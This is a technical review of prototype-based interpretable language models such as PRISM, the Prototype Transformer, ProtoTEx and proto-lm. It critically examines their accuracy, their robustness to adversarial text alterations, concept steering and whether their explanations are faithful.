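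On a model with 124 million parameters, PRISM was 470 times faster than EK-FAC. Nearly all of the gain comes from the stored records, since PRISM was only twice as fast without them. EK-FAC can use stored records too, but its records preserved less of the ranking when Ley and colleagues compressed them to the same size as PRISM's.

There is much weaker evidence that PRISM's scores are accurate than that they are fast to compute. With the shortcut and the stored records, PRISM kept about 80 percent of the sequences that its own full calculation ranked in the top 5 percent. Its rankings also overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's. But the test covered only five prompts, and EK-FAC is an approximation that Ley and colleagues say they don't treat as ground truth.

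They have not yet tested whether removing the top-ranked examples and retraining would change the predictions as expected. This test would be useful because the score measures only a training example's effects on the prototypes, but the example also changes the transformer layers that determine which prototypes become active.

### Labels written by a language model

Nobody is likely to name 16,384 prototypes by hand, so Ley and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4. For each prototype, it received the tokens with the highest class weights and summaries of the training contexts where the prototype was most active, and wrote a short name and description. It then sorted the prototypes into broad categories. Here are four of the results:

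| Label | Training context | Tokens with the highest class weights |
|---|---|---|
| Place-name completion | "The Riverwalk in San" | Francisco, Diego, Antonio |
| Year numbers | "which lasted until America entered World War II in" | 1945, 1941, 1944 |
| Instruction verbs | "For more information, please" | visit, contact, see |
| Psychological concepts | "aims to build a sense of" | purpose, belonging, ownership |

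The contexts and tokens are easy to understand. The place-name prototype favours "Francisco" even though the Riverwalk is in San Antonio, and the year prototype favours 1945 even though America entered the war in 1941. These prototypes each narrow down the kind of word that comes next, but the correct word has to come from the other prototypes or the residual.

The label "psychological concepts" is doubtful. Another context for the same prototype also ends in "a sense of", so "words that follow 'a sense of'" might describe it better. Ley and colleagues intend the labels only as lightweight summaries. That seems right, because they didn't test whether the labels predict when a prototype will be active.

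According to Ley and Adebayo, about 35 percent of the model's prototypes deal with parts of words and another 20 percent with grammar. Medicine and biology account for about 7 percent, and science and technology for about 5 percent. A typical explanation will therefore contain many prototypes that have little to do with the subject of the text.

### Adjusting prototypes to answer questions

Because each prototype adds to the logits separately, developers can change its contribution without retraining the model. Ley and colleagues tested this with controllers, which are small sets of learned corrections. They froze the largest PRISM model trained on FineWeb-Edu and used each test's training questions to learn which active prototypes should raise or lower an answer's score. For comparison, they trained similar controllers on the features of a sparse autoencoder.

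| Test | PRISM | With prototype controller | With autoencoder controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86% | 43.24% | 43.37% |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20% | 37.20% | 34.20% |
| ARC Challenge | 30.38% | 31.50% | 29.44% |
| ARC Easy | 54.88% | 61.27% | 56.58% |
| Average | 40.58% | 43.30% | 40.90% |

More than half of the total gain comes from ARC Easy, and the average gain on the other three tests is 1.5 points. Ley and colleagues excluded tests with two answer options from the average because neither controller helped consistently. The comparison also favours prototypes because the autoencoder trained on 10 million tokens and PRISM's prototypes trained on 10 billion.

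The corrections are easy to inspect. For example, one question asks what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb. PRISM first chose "white light". The controller weakened a prototype for colours and brightness and strengthened prototypes for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". The training texts around the strengthened prototypes include passages about bulbs converting electricity into heat. These passages plausibly explain the correction, although the controller never uses them to choose an answer.

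### Suppressing sexual content

In another experiment, Ley and colleagues tried to stop the model from writing sexual content. They searched the prototypes' top tokens for keywords and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. They then generated 50,000 pairs of texts, with and without suppression, and had a Mistral language model score each text from 0 to 2 for sexual content and for writing quality.

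Suppression lowered the average score for sexual content from 0.668 to 0.154. Of the 555 texts that originally scored 2, 475 fell to 0 and the rest to 1. Average quality hardly changed, going from 1.010 to 1.003.

This is a strong effect for such a simple change, but it required more than removing the prototypes. The method adds −5 times each flagged prototype's contribution, so a prototype that originally added 1 to a token's logit now subtracts 4. The method also applies to flagged prototypes that were not among the active ones. The experiment therefore shows that pushing the model away from these prototypes works, but it does not show that they were the source of the content.

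Suppression also had side effects. Of the 17,170 texts that originally scored 0, 2,060 (12 percent) scored higher after suppression, perhaps partly because the model samples its words at random. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that some flagged prototypes concern gender in general. One has "woman", "transgender" and "lesbian" among its top tokens, so suppressing it could also affect ordinary writing about these groups.

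The quality score is a weak check as well. A score of 1 means a text is understandable but awkward, and the judge didn't compare the two versions. In one example, the suppressed text moves from pornography to Japanese characters and then to the economy, yet gets the same score as the original.

### The Prototype Transformer

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes to pass information between tokens. In an ordinary transformer, self-attention lets each token gather information directly from every earlier token, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. The Prototype Transformer instead sends this information through 32 channels in each layer, each with one prototype, so computation grows only in proportion to length.

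A prototype here is a vector of parameters that controls what enters and leaves its channel:

1. **Writing.** The layer compares each token's vector with the 32 prototypes and uses softmax to divide the token among the channels.
2. **Storing.** Each channel k keeps a weighted average of the earlier tokens. A token's weight is its share from step 1 multiplied by βₖⁿ, where n is the token's age in steps and βₖ is a learned number between 0 and 1.
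3. **Reading.** The layer compares the current token with the prototypes, after a learned adjustment, to decide how much to read from each channel.
4. **Combining.** It adds up the channels' contents using these reading weights and passes the result on.

Suppose a channel has β = 0.5. The word "women", two steps back, has a share of 0.8, and the word "in", one step back, has a share of 0.1. Their weights are 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so 80 percent of the channel's content comes from "women".

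The plain-language summary of *Prototype Transformer* compares prototypes to "shared concept channels". If several unrelated meanings enter the same channel, the average blurs them together, and Yordanov and colleagues argue that this encourages each prototype to specialise. For example, one prototype in layer 9 responds to words such as "women" and "girls", and another in the same layer responds to dates and historical periods.

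No loss term keeps these prototypes close to training examples. Yordanov and colleagues interpret a prototype by looking at the sentences that activate it most, as researchers do with the parts of an ordinary network.

### How clear the concepts are

Yordanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the ten sentences that most strongly activated each prototype and asked it to rate, from 1 to 10, how clearly one theme stood out. It also counted the unrelated themes:

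| What GPT-5.1 rated | Clarity | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.52 | 3.86 |
| Autoencoder features with the highest variance | 5.91 | 4.33 |
| Ordinary attention heads | 5.02 | 5.02 |
| Random sentences | 3.20 | 6.97 |

The prototypes are clearer than attention heads, the corresponding parts of an ordinary transformer. But a prototype's ten sentences cover almost four themes on average, which is far from one concept per prototype. One prototype is labelled "educational or expository texts", which would fit much of the training data. Yordanov and colleagues warn that some prototypes still mix several meanings and that the labels are approximations.

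The small lead over autoencoder features is less certain. Yordanov and colleagues rated only 32 of the 4,096 features in each layer, choosing those with the highest variance or frequency, and they think this choice favored the autoencoder. It may instead have put it at a disadvantage, because features that are active very often tend to be general.

### Scaling and language understanding

Yordanov and colleagues compared the Prototype Transformer with three other designs trained on the same 250 million tokens. LLaMA here is a small transformer with the design of Meta's LLaMA models. Mamba and DeltaNet, like the Prototype Transformer, need computation that grows in proportion to text length. GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks.

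| Model | Perplexity | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA design | 25.8 | 71.6 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 | 67.6 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 |

The Prototype Transformer's perplexity is 14 percent higher than that of the LLaMA design. The gap was 15 percent for much smaller versions trained on less data, so it barely changed with scale.

Longer texts are a bigger problem. When the small models could use 2,048 tokens of context instead of 1,024, the Prototype Transformer's perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0, while the other three improved slightly. Its 32 channels seem to have too little room for so much text, and doubling the size of the model's vectors mostly fixed the problem. The weakness is unfortunate because the design should be most useful for long texts. It processes text faster than the LLaMA design at lengths of about 32,000 tokens or more, although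 DeltaNet is much faster than both at 32,000.

Yordanov and colleagues also report that the Prototype Transformer writes better text than the LLaMA design, with ratings of 1,021 and 975 on the Elo scale used in chess. With that difference, the Prototype Transformer would win about 57 percent of comparisons. A small language model judged the text. Both models wrote poorly, and one sample from the Prototype Transformer repeats several times that prostate cancer is more common in men than in women.

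### Editing the Prototype Transformer

Yordanov and colleagues tested whether prototypes do what their labels suggest by blocking all writing to one channel and measuring the probability of a related word. Blocking the "female" prototype lowered the probability of "women" in one sentence from 3.2 to 2.7 percent, a relative drop of 16.6 percent. Blocking a "male" prototype in the same layer raised the probability to 3.8 percent, and blocking an unrelated one barely changed it.

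Most effects were smaller. Across the test sentences, blocking the "female" prototype lowered the probability of "women" by 3.1 percent on average, though it rose in two sentences. The largest average effect was 10 percent, for "New Zealand".

Yordanov and colleagues call these edits "highly surgical" because perplexity usually changed by less than 1 percent. But the intended effects were also small, which makes the small side effects less impressive. A developer who wanted to stop the model from using a concept would need a much stronger method.

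The results also vary between training runs, but Yordanov and colleagues found a prototype for COVID-19 in all three of their runs, which is good evidence that such concepts emerge reliably. In one run, blocking this prototype changed the probability of "COVID" by between −22 and +27 percent, depending on the sentence. A label can therefore describe when a prototype is active without predicting the effect of blocking it.

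### Comparing the two designs

| | PRISM | Prototype Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What a prototype is | The centre of a cluster of training contexts | A vector that controls a channel between tokens |
| Location | After the last layer | In every layer |
| Number in the largest model | 16,384 | 384 (32 in each of 12 layers) |
| Link to training text | Two losses keep prototypes near real embeddings | None required |
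| Effect on a token's logit | Exact contribution | Only measurable by experiment |

PRISM is closer to the classifiers described earlier. It explains the language model's own logits rather than those of a surrogate. Ley and colleagues point out that in the Prototype Transformer, "prototype" refers to communication channels, not examples.

The Prototype Transformer reveals more about what happens inside the network because its gates show which tokens enter each channel and when later tokens read from it, though not what the stored vectors mean. Information can also bypass the channels, since each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and feed-forward networks process the result before the next layer.

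PRISM can't show why a particular prototype became active. Up to 48 ordinary transformer layers produce the embedding before it is compared with the prototypes, and the explanation doesn't cover these layers. Ley and colleagues suggest adding prototypes to them as well, so that users could trace an active prototype back to earlier ones. With 32 active prototypes per token in every layer, users would also need a way to find the few that mattered.

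## Benchmark evidence on accuracy and robustness

A prototype layer outputs only an input's similarities to a set of prototypes, so it could discard information that a classifier needs. The fairest way to measure the effect on accuracy is to train the same encoder twice, once with a prototype layer and once with an ordinary classification head. Published comparisons mostly find that the layer itself reduces accuracy only slightly, but that projecting prototypes onto real text can reduce it a lot.

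### Recurrent networks and sentence prototypes

Ming and colleagues, who introduced ProSeNet, found it almost as accurate as an LSTM without prototypes. On short Yelp reviews, ProSeNet reached 95.5 percent accuracy and the LSTM reached 95.6 percent. On proteins, ProSeNet reached 97.0 percent and the LSTM 97.4 percent.

Hong and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they reran ProSeNet on six review datasets. A plain LSTM was more accurate on all six, by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points. Hong and colleagues were promoting their own model, ProtoryNet, and may have spent less effort tuning ProSeNet. Most of their reviews were also longer than the ones ProSeNet's designers used.

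| Model | Average accuracy on six review datasets |
|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 94.5% |
| ProtoryNet, fine-tuned encoder | 92.7% |
| Plain LSTM | 90.0% |
| ProSeNet | 88.4% |
| ProtoryNet, fixed encoder | 88.3% |
| Bag of words | 85.8% |

ProtoryNet's best version is 1.9 points less accurate than DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The two models use different encoders, so the prototypes may not account for the whole gap. Fine-tuning ProtoryNet's encoder has a larger effect, raising accuracy by 4.4 points.

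The bag-of-words model gives each word a weight and ignores word order. Its accuracy on IMDB film reviews was 87.7 percent, slightly higher than that of ProSeNet (86.3) and ProtoryNet with a fixed encoder (87.1). A list of word weights is also easy to read, so neither prototype model has an obvious advantage in readability.

The advantage of sentence prototypes on longer Yelp reviews mostly holds for other datasets. On reviews of 25 words or more, ProtoryNet with a fixed encoder was more accurate than ProSeNet on five of the six datasets. The exception was Rotten Tomatoes, where ProSeNet reached 85.9 percent accuracy and ProtoryNet 80.9 percent. On shorter reviews, ProSeNet was more accurate on three datasets, equally accurate on two and less accurate on one.

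### The cost of projection

Proto-Trex offers a cleaner comparison because Friedrich and colleagues tested each encoder with and without prototypes. They also measured accuracy before and after projection for the two sentence-level encoders. The figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50 percent:

| Encoder and dataset | Ordinary head | Prototypes before projection | Prototypes after projection |
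|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, Yelp | 94.9% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| SBERT, film reviews | 84.6% | 83.2% | 80.1% |
| SBERT, toxic comments | 84.4% | 83.1% | 73.2% |
| CLIP, Yelp | 93.8% | 93.4% | 87.2% |
| CLIP, film reviews | 75.5% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| CLIP, toxic comments | 80.8% | 80.7% | 67.8% |

Before projection, prototypes lower the score by less than two points in every row. Projection then lowers it by up to 13 more points. With CLIP on toxic comments, projection removes about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. These models have only ten prototypes and a frozen encoder, so a model with more prototypes or a fine-tuned encoder might lose less.

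The word-level versions skip projection, and their accuracy is closer to that of an ordinary classification head. Prototypes changed accuracy by −1.0 to +1.8 points with DistilBERT and by −2.5 to +2.6 points with GPT-2.

Prototypes appeared to raise BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 61.5 percent with an ordinary classification head to 75.5 percent. The gain probably reflects a poor baseline, because the smaller DistilBERT reached 79.6 percent with the same kind of ordinary head.

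### Fine-tuned transformers

Das and colleagues report that ProtoTEx detected propaganda as well as its encoder, BART-large, did without prototypes. Both had a macro-F1 of 0.75, where F1 combines precision and recall and macro-F1 averages it across classes. On the propaganda class alone, F1 was 0.64 with prototypes and 0.65 without.

This result depended on the negative prototype and interleaved training. Without them, macro-F1 was 0.62. Nearly all of the loss was on propaganda, where F1 fell to 0.40; on harmless sentences, F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the full model. A nearest-neighbour classifier built on BART-large reached a macro-F1 of 0.67, so learned prototypes can do considerably better than direct comparison with training sentences.

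Xie and colleagues tested proto-lm with five encoders on up to seven tasks. In 25 of the 32 comparisons, its score was within one point of the same encoder with an ordinary head. All seven larger differences favoured proto-lm, and the largest was 6.1 points on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, and results on such small datasets can vary considerably between training runs. On MNLI, a similar task with about 390,000 examples, proto-lm was slightly worse than the ordinary models with every encoder. Xie and colleagues tuned proto-lm separately for each task but took most of the ordinary models' scores from earlier publications, so some of the gains on RTE may come from tuning.

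On WNLI, another of the seven tasks, Proto-lm and the ordinary models had accuracies between 48 and 56 percent, which is close to chance for a yes-or-no question. Proto-lm matched the ordinary models mainly because none of them had learned the task.

Prototypes reduced performance in some biomedical tests by Xie and colleagues, who nevertheless conclude that interpretability comes without a loss of performance. With the BioGPT encoder, prototypes lowered F1 on cancer research abstracts from 85.1 to 82.8 percent. They also increased the error in judging how similar two sentences are, by 7 percent with BioGPT and 16 percent with PubMedBERT.

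Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens is more accurate than its own encoder, MPNet, on all seven of their datasets, by an average of 2.0 points. The largest gain is on IMDB, from 84.6 to 90.3 percent, but the bag-of-words model reached 87.7 percent there, so the MPNet baseline seems weak.

ProtoLens's lead over ProtoryNet depends on which version of ProtoryNet is the baseline. The ProtoryNet figures in Wei and Zhu's ProtoLens paper match those of the version with a fixed encoder. On the five datasets that both papers use, ProtoLens leads that version by 3.4 points on average but leads the fine-tuned version by only 0.3. On IMDB, the fine-tuned ProtoryNet is ahead, at 91.4 percent.

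### Why the scores don't form a ranking

Even scores on the same kind of data aren't directly comparable. Ming and colleagues used Yelp reviews of at most about 25 words, Friedrich and colleagues removed texts of more than 40 tokens, and Hong and colleagues used mostly longer reviews. ProSeNet scored 95.5 percent on Yelp in Ming and colleagues' tests and 93.2 percent in Hong and colleagues' rerun. That 2.3-point difference is larger than the 0.9-point gap between ProtoryNet (96.2 percent) and Proto-Trex with GPT-2 (95.3 percent).

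The models also differ in their encoders, tuning and number of prototypes. Proto-Trex has ten prototypes and proto-lm has up to 1,400, so a user may have much more to read with one model than with another of similar accuracy.

Most of the tasks involve sentiment or topics, which a model can often identify from individual words. On DBPedia, for example, the bag-of-words model reached 99.3 percent in Wei and Zhu's tests and ProtoLens reached 99.5 percent. A task this easy can't show whether prototypes would lose important information on a harder one.

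### General-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model can attempt these tasks from an instruction and a list of class names, without any labelled examples. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned encoders with two such models, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Both models came out in 2024, so these results come from a revised version of the paper:

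| Model | AG News | DBPedia (nine classes) | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 93.8% | 91.4% | 97.5% | 93.1% |
| BART with prototypes | 93.5% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 68.4% | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 | 68.2% | 49.8% | 93.6% | 76.0% |

GPT-4o did best on IMDB film reviews but was far behind on topic classification. The class names probably explain part of the gap. In DBPedia, descriptions of court cases belong to a class called "UnitOfWork", which is hard to guess without a definition or an example.

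Scores also depend on the setup. Wei and Zhu measured only 81.3 percent on IMDB for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the topic scores of these two models are a poor guide to what current models can do, especially with better instructions. On IMDB sentiment, even GPT-4o left little room for improvement. The main reasons to use a small prototype classifier today are its low running costs and its explanations, rather than higher accuracy.

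### Robustness to altered text

Small changes to a text, such as misspellings and synonyms, can change a classifier's answer even when they don't change how a person would understand the text. Sourati and colleagues mainly tested whether prototypes make a classifier more robust to such changes. They compared BERT, BART and ELECTRA encoders with and without a prototype layer. They trained only the last layer of the encoder in both versions, which makes the comparison a good test of the prototype layer.

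The robustness tests used five attack programs. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, while BAE uses a BERT model to generate replacements that fit the context. DeepWordBug changes characters, and TextBugger changes both characters and words. In one altered text, "embarrassingly foolish" became "embarrassing 1 y fo 0 lish".

In the targeted test, the program tries changes on the classifier itself until it gives a wrong answer. In the static test, the classifier receives altered texts that have already fooled three other models. The table averages the results over three datasets, five attacks and three encoders:

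| Model | Successful targeted attacks (lower is better) | Accuracy on static attacks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 59.6% | 75.7% |
| With prototypes, best settings | 37.8% | 79.6% |
| With prototypes, average over all settings | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Ordinary encoder, also trained on altered texts | – | 82.7% |

Prototypes clearly helped against targeted attacks, even with average settings. Against static attacks, they helped only with well-chosen settings, and training an ordinary encoder on altered texts worked better. That training requires a supply of altered texts, which a prototype layer does not need.

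Results from the best settings overestimate robustness, because Sourati and colleagues used the attack results to select the most robust settings from 270 possible combinations of the number of prototypes, the distance measure and the strength of three losses. The average across settings is probably too pessimistic, because it includes extreme settings such as two prototypes for nine classes. A developer who chose sensible settings in advance would probably get a result between the two.

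Prototypes helped more consistently in one static test, which used 148 sentences from AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered texts that people had checked. Prototypes raised average accuracy from 38.7 to 47.0 percent across all settings, and to 55.7 percent with the best settings.

The targeted test may exaggerate the benefit of a prototype layer. Attack programs such as PWWS use changes in the classifier's probabilities to decide which words to replace. If a prototype layer makes those probabilities less informative, the program may miss replacements that would fool the classifier. Static attacks avoid this problem because they don't search for weaknesses in the classifier being tested, and the gains against them were smaller.

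Some alterations also change the meaning. In one example, the program replaces "Diocese of Barra" with "Bishop of Barra", and the prototype model still labels the text a place. Sourati and colleagues count this as correct, although a bishop is a person. In another, the program changes a description of Saint Eigrad to refer to a "street of North Wales". The model's two most influential prototypes change from ones for people and organisations to ones for places, and its answer changes to a place as well. The prototypes make this mistake easy to follow, although the altered text does mention a street.

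When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts, accuracy fell only slightly, by an average of 0.9 points for models without prototypes and 0.5 points for models with them. Prototypes therefore help mainly with text that someone has deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

Robustness depended most on two design choices:

- **Number of prototypes:** models with only two did badly, but increasing the number beyond four made little difference.
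- **Clustering loss:** giving this loss a very high weight made models easier to fool.

The distance measure, the separation loss and the evidence loss had little effect. The result for the evidence loss suggests that developers can keep prototypes close to real examples without making the classifier less robust.

In Sourati and colleagues' tests on unaltered text, prototypes changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points on AG News, DBPedia and IMDB. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, they lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with BART and 6.1 with BERT, although the paper says that prototypes did not reduce accuracy on unaltered text. With ELECTRA, the reported accuracy on SST-2 rises from 87.6 to 98.5 percent. The higher figure may be an error, since it exceeds every SST-2 score in Xie and colleagues' tests, which included much larger encoders.

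### What equal accuracy shows

If a prototype model is as accurate as an ordinary one, the inputs' similarities to its prototypes contain enough information to predict the labels. This does not show that the explanation is right. For example, in a model without projection, such as proto-lm, a developer could shuffle the displayed texts among the prototypes without changing any prediction.

Moving the prototypes themselves can also leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose a classifier scores each of two classes by minus the squared distance to its prototype. The positive prototype is at (1, 0) and the negative one is at (−1, 0). For an embedding (x, y), the positive class leads by

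[(x + 1)² + y²] − [(x − 1)² + y²] = 4x.

If both prototypes move up by 50, to (1, 50) and (−1, 50), the lead is still 4x. Every prediction and probability stays the same, but the training texts nearest to the prototypes may be completely different. An evidence loss would be lower for whichever pair is closer to real examples, but accuracy is the same for both.

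## What the arithmetic shows about faithfulness

Equal accuracy does not show whether the displayed texts explain a model's predictions. A more direct check is to compare the explanation with the formula that produces the class scores. Koulogeorge and colleagues made this comparison for three transformer models in 2025 and found two places where the explanation differs from the computation.

The claim being tested was that prototype explanations are faithful by design. Das and colleagues say this of ProtoTEx. Xie and colleagues make a similar claim for proto-lm, arguing that one can observe exactly how much each prototype contributes to the output.

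The argument comes from ProtoPNet, the image model. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a researcher can search an ordinary network for examples that strongly activate one of its parts, but those examples play no role in the network's calculations, so they may explain its predictions poorly. ProtoPNet avoids this problem through projection. ProtoTEx and proto-lm make the same argument but omit the projection that supports it.

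### Ranking prototypes by closeness

ProtoTEx and proto-lm explain a prediction by showing the prototypes nearest to the input. But contributions also depend on class weights, so the nearest prototype need not be the most important. In this invented example, a model labels a restaurant review "negative":

| Prototype | Similarity | Class weight (negative) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was cold" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
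| "We waited an hour" | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| "Never coming back" | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.20 |

The nearest prototype contributes only 8 percent of the score, while the most distant one contributes more than half. A display that shows only the nearest prototype would therefore show the one that contributes least to the score.

This also happens in trained models. When ProSeNet classified the glowing review, the least similar of the three displayed prototypes contributed the most. Koulogeorge and colleagues illustrate the problem with a diagram and one ProtoTEx prediction, but they don't report how often the rankings by similarity and by contribution disagree. The disagreement may be small in proto-lm, where every prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class. If training leaves these weights close to 1, the nearest prototypes of the predicted class also contribute the most.

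### Negative class weights

Both models also allow negative class weights, so a class can win because a prototype lowers its rival's score. Suppose two prototypes have these weights:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "negative" | Weight for "positive" | Added to "negative" | Added to "positive" | Added to the lead of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was cold" | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 0.08 | −1.60 | 1.68 |
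| "Never coming back" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

"Never coming back" adds the most to the winning score, but the cold soup accounts for 77 percent of the lead. Ranking the two by their contribution to the predicted class would therefore put them in the wrong order.

Koulogeorge and colleagues propose keeping all class weights positive. This can help, but it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding 2 to both weights of the cold soup prototype makes them 2.1 and 0 without changing any probability. The prototype then contributes 1.68 to "negative" and correctly ranks first. But adding 9 to both weights of "Never coming back" makes them 10 and 9, also without changing any probability. That prototype then contributes 5.0 to "negative" and ranks first again, although it still adds only 0.5 to the lead.

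A more reliable method is to rank prototypes by how much they add to the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, because adding a constant to a prototype's weights doesn't change that amount.

### Showing a text that isn't the prototype

The second fault is that ProtoTEx, proto-lm and ProtoPatient show the training text nearest to each prototype, but only the prototype's own vector affects the class scores.

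Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the faithfulness gap in proto-lm and ProtoTEx on two datasets: SST-5, a set of sentences from film reviews graded on a five-point scale, and HoC, a set of cancer research abstracts. The gap was above zero for every prototype in both models.

This result was almost certain in advance, because a vector that training can move freely will hardly ever land exactly on the embedding of a training text. The size of the gap matters more than its existence. If e is the embedding of the input, p is the prototype and s is the embedding of the displayed text, the triangle inequality gives

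|‖e − s‖ − ‖e − p‖| ≤ ‖p − s‖.

The input's distance to the displayed text differs from its distance to the prototype by at most the gap. Suppose a review is 2.0 from a prototype and the gap is 0.5. The displayed text is then between 1.5 and 2.5 from the review. In proto-lm, where similarity is the inverse of distance, the review's similarity would be 0.50 to the prototype and between 0.40 and 0.67 to the displayed text. With a gap of 0.1, that range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.53, so the text is a good substitute for the prototype.

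Gaps are hard to compare across models because the models' distances can differ in scale. A gap of 0.5 would be tiny in a model where inputs are usually 50 from the nearest prototype. Koulogeorge and colleagues found a smaller gap in ProtoPatient than in the other two models and conclude that it is probably more faithful. However, ProtoPatient reduces its vectors to a third as many coordinates. If the typical difference per coordinate is the same, this alone makes distances smaller by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

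### The proposed remedy

Koulogeorge and colleagues call their remedy Faithful Alignment. It makes three changes:

1. Rank prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class, and show the ones that contribute the most.
2. Don't allow negative class weights.
3. After training, project each prototype onto the nearest embedding of a training text.

The second change differs between the models. ProtoPatient has no class weights, so it needs only projection. In proto-lm, Koulogeorge and colleagues set each prototype's weights to zero after training for every class but its own. Each prototype then supports only one class, which rules out misleading pairs of weights such as 10 for one class and 9 for another.

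The remedy should do little harm if proto-lm's weights are still near their starting values of 1 and −0.5. Adding 0.5 to every weight would change them to 1.5 and 0 without affecting any probability. The remedy's weights of 1 and 0 are two thirds as large, so they shrink the differences between class scores by a third, which makes the model less confident but doesn't change its predictions.

Ruling out negative weights suits ProtoTEx less well, because its final layer receives distances instead of similarities. A positive weight raises a class's score as the input gets further from the prototype. Suppose a review is at a distance of 1 from a prototype of praise and 4 from a prototype of complaint. Without negative weights, the model can recognise the review as positive only by its distance from the complaint. If that distance counts towards "positive" and the distance from the praise counts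 towards "negative", both with a weight of 1, "positive" scores 4 and "negative" scores 1.

The complaint contributes most to "positive", so the remedy would show the user a complaint to explain a positive label. This explanation reflects the computation, but anyone who expects the displayed text to resemble the review would misunderstand it. Converting distances into similarities first, as ProSeNet does, would solve the problem.

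### Effects on accuracy

In their abstract, Koulogeorge and colleagues state that the remedy achieves faithfulness "without compromising model performance". They tested it on up to five tasks, with five encoders for proto-lm and ProtoTEx and three for ProtoPatient. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Average change | Largest gain | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
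| proto-lm | +0.72 | +9.7 (BERT, HoC) | −5.5 (RoBERTa, SST-5) |
| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | +2.3 (RoBERTa, SST-5) | −14.5 (BART, RTE) |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | +4.3 (BART, RTE) | −4.1 (BART, SST-5) |

(These are the published averages. The individual results average −3.12 for ProtoTEx and +0.74 for ProtoPatient.)

The statement is reasonable for proto-lm and ProtoPatient. More than half of proto-lm's total gain comes from one result, BERT on the cancer abstracts, but the average change without it is still +0.3 points.

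The statement is wrong for ProtoTEx with three of the five encoders. The losses are largest on RTE and on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question:

| Encoder in ProtoTEx | QNLI before | QNLI after | RTE before | RTE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.3% | 82.0% | 66.7% | 53.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.3% | 83.5% | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| BART-large | 93.2% | 88.9% | 77.6% | 63.1% |
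| ELECTRA | 92.2% | 92.3% | 73.2% | 72.2% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 93.6% | 93.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% |

Guessing would be right about half the time on RTE, so the remedy removes more than half of BART's advantage over guessing and leaves BERT and RoBERTa barely better than guessing.

Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that the losses occur because ProtoTEx does not assign its prototypes to classes before training. Projection may then move a prototype that mostly supports one class onto a text from another. This is plausible, and one could test it by searching only texts from the class that each prototype supports most, much as they did for proto-lm. They also note that the remedy works better with more recent encoders, but age alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since ELECTRA came out in 2020, only a year after BART.

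The ban on negative weights could also be responsible for the lower accuracy. It doesn't limit what the model can compute, since adding a constant to a prototype's weights can make them all positive, but it may make training harder. Testing the ban and the projection separately would show which lowers accuracy.

The results are also weak evidence about the original ProtoTEx. Koulogeorge and colleagues did not test their version on propaganda, and they gave it between 200 and 1,000 prototypes, whereas Das and colleagues used 20.

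Another weakness is that some of the models were not very accurate even before projection. Xie and colleagues reported RTE accuracies of 88.6 percent for proto-lm with RoBERTa-large and 89.2 percent with BART-large. In the later paper, the same combinations start at 62.1 and 75.1 percent. Projection might reduce accuracy more in a well-trained model, because its accuracy is further above chance.

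Three smaller experiments give some guidance on when projection works:

- **Amount of training text:** Koulogeorge and colleagues projected 24 proto-lm models, with 1 to 100 prototypes per class, onto training sets of different sizes. Accuracy generally fell sharply when there were many prototypes but few texts, probably because many prototypes landed on the same texts.
- **New kinds of text:** They trained models on sentences from film reviews and tested them on full-length reviews and tweets. The models with the remedy were more accurate on both, and their lead grew with the number of prototypes.
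- **Nearest neighbours:** On the cancer abstracts, proto-lm with the remedy and many prototypes was more accurate than nearest-neighbour classifiers.

The accuracy results also help show how much the faithfulness gap matters. Projection replaces each prototype with the embedding of the text that users see. If the predictions hardly change, that text was already a good substitute for the prototype. ProtoPatient is the clearest test because it needs only projection. On QNLI, its accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points with any encoder. The share of individual predictions that change would be a better measure, since gains and losses can cancel out in the accuracy figure.

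### Which models have these faults

Koulogeorge and colleagues conclude that current prototype-based language models are not faithful, but they examined only three. ProtoTEx and proto-lm have both faults, and ProtoPatient has only the second.

ProSeNet had already avoided most of the problem in 2019 by combining non-negative weights with projection. Ming and colleagues projected every four epochs and report training lengths of 24, 36 and 40 epochs, all multiples of four, so training may well have ended with a projection. However, ProSeNet still selects which prototypes to display by similarity, so the explanation could omit a less similar prototype with a high class weight.

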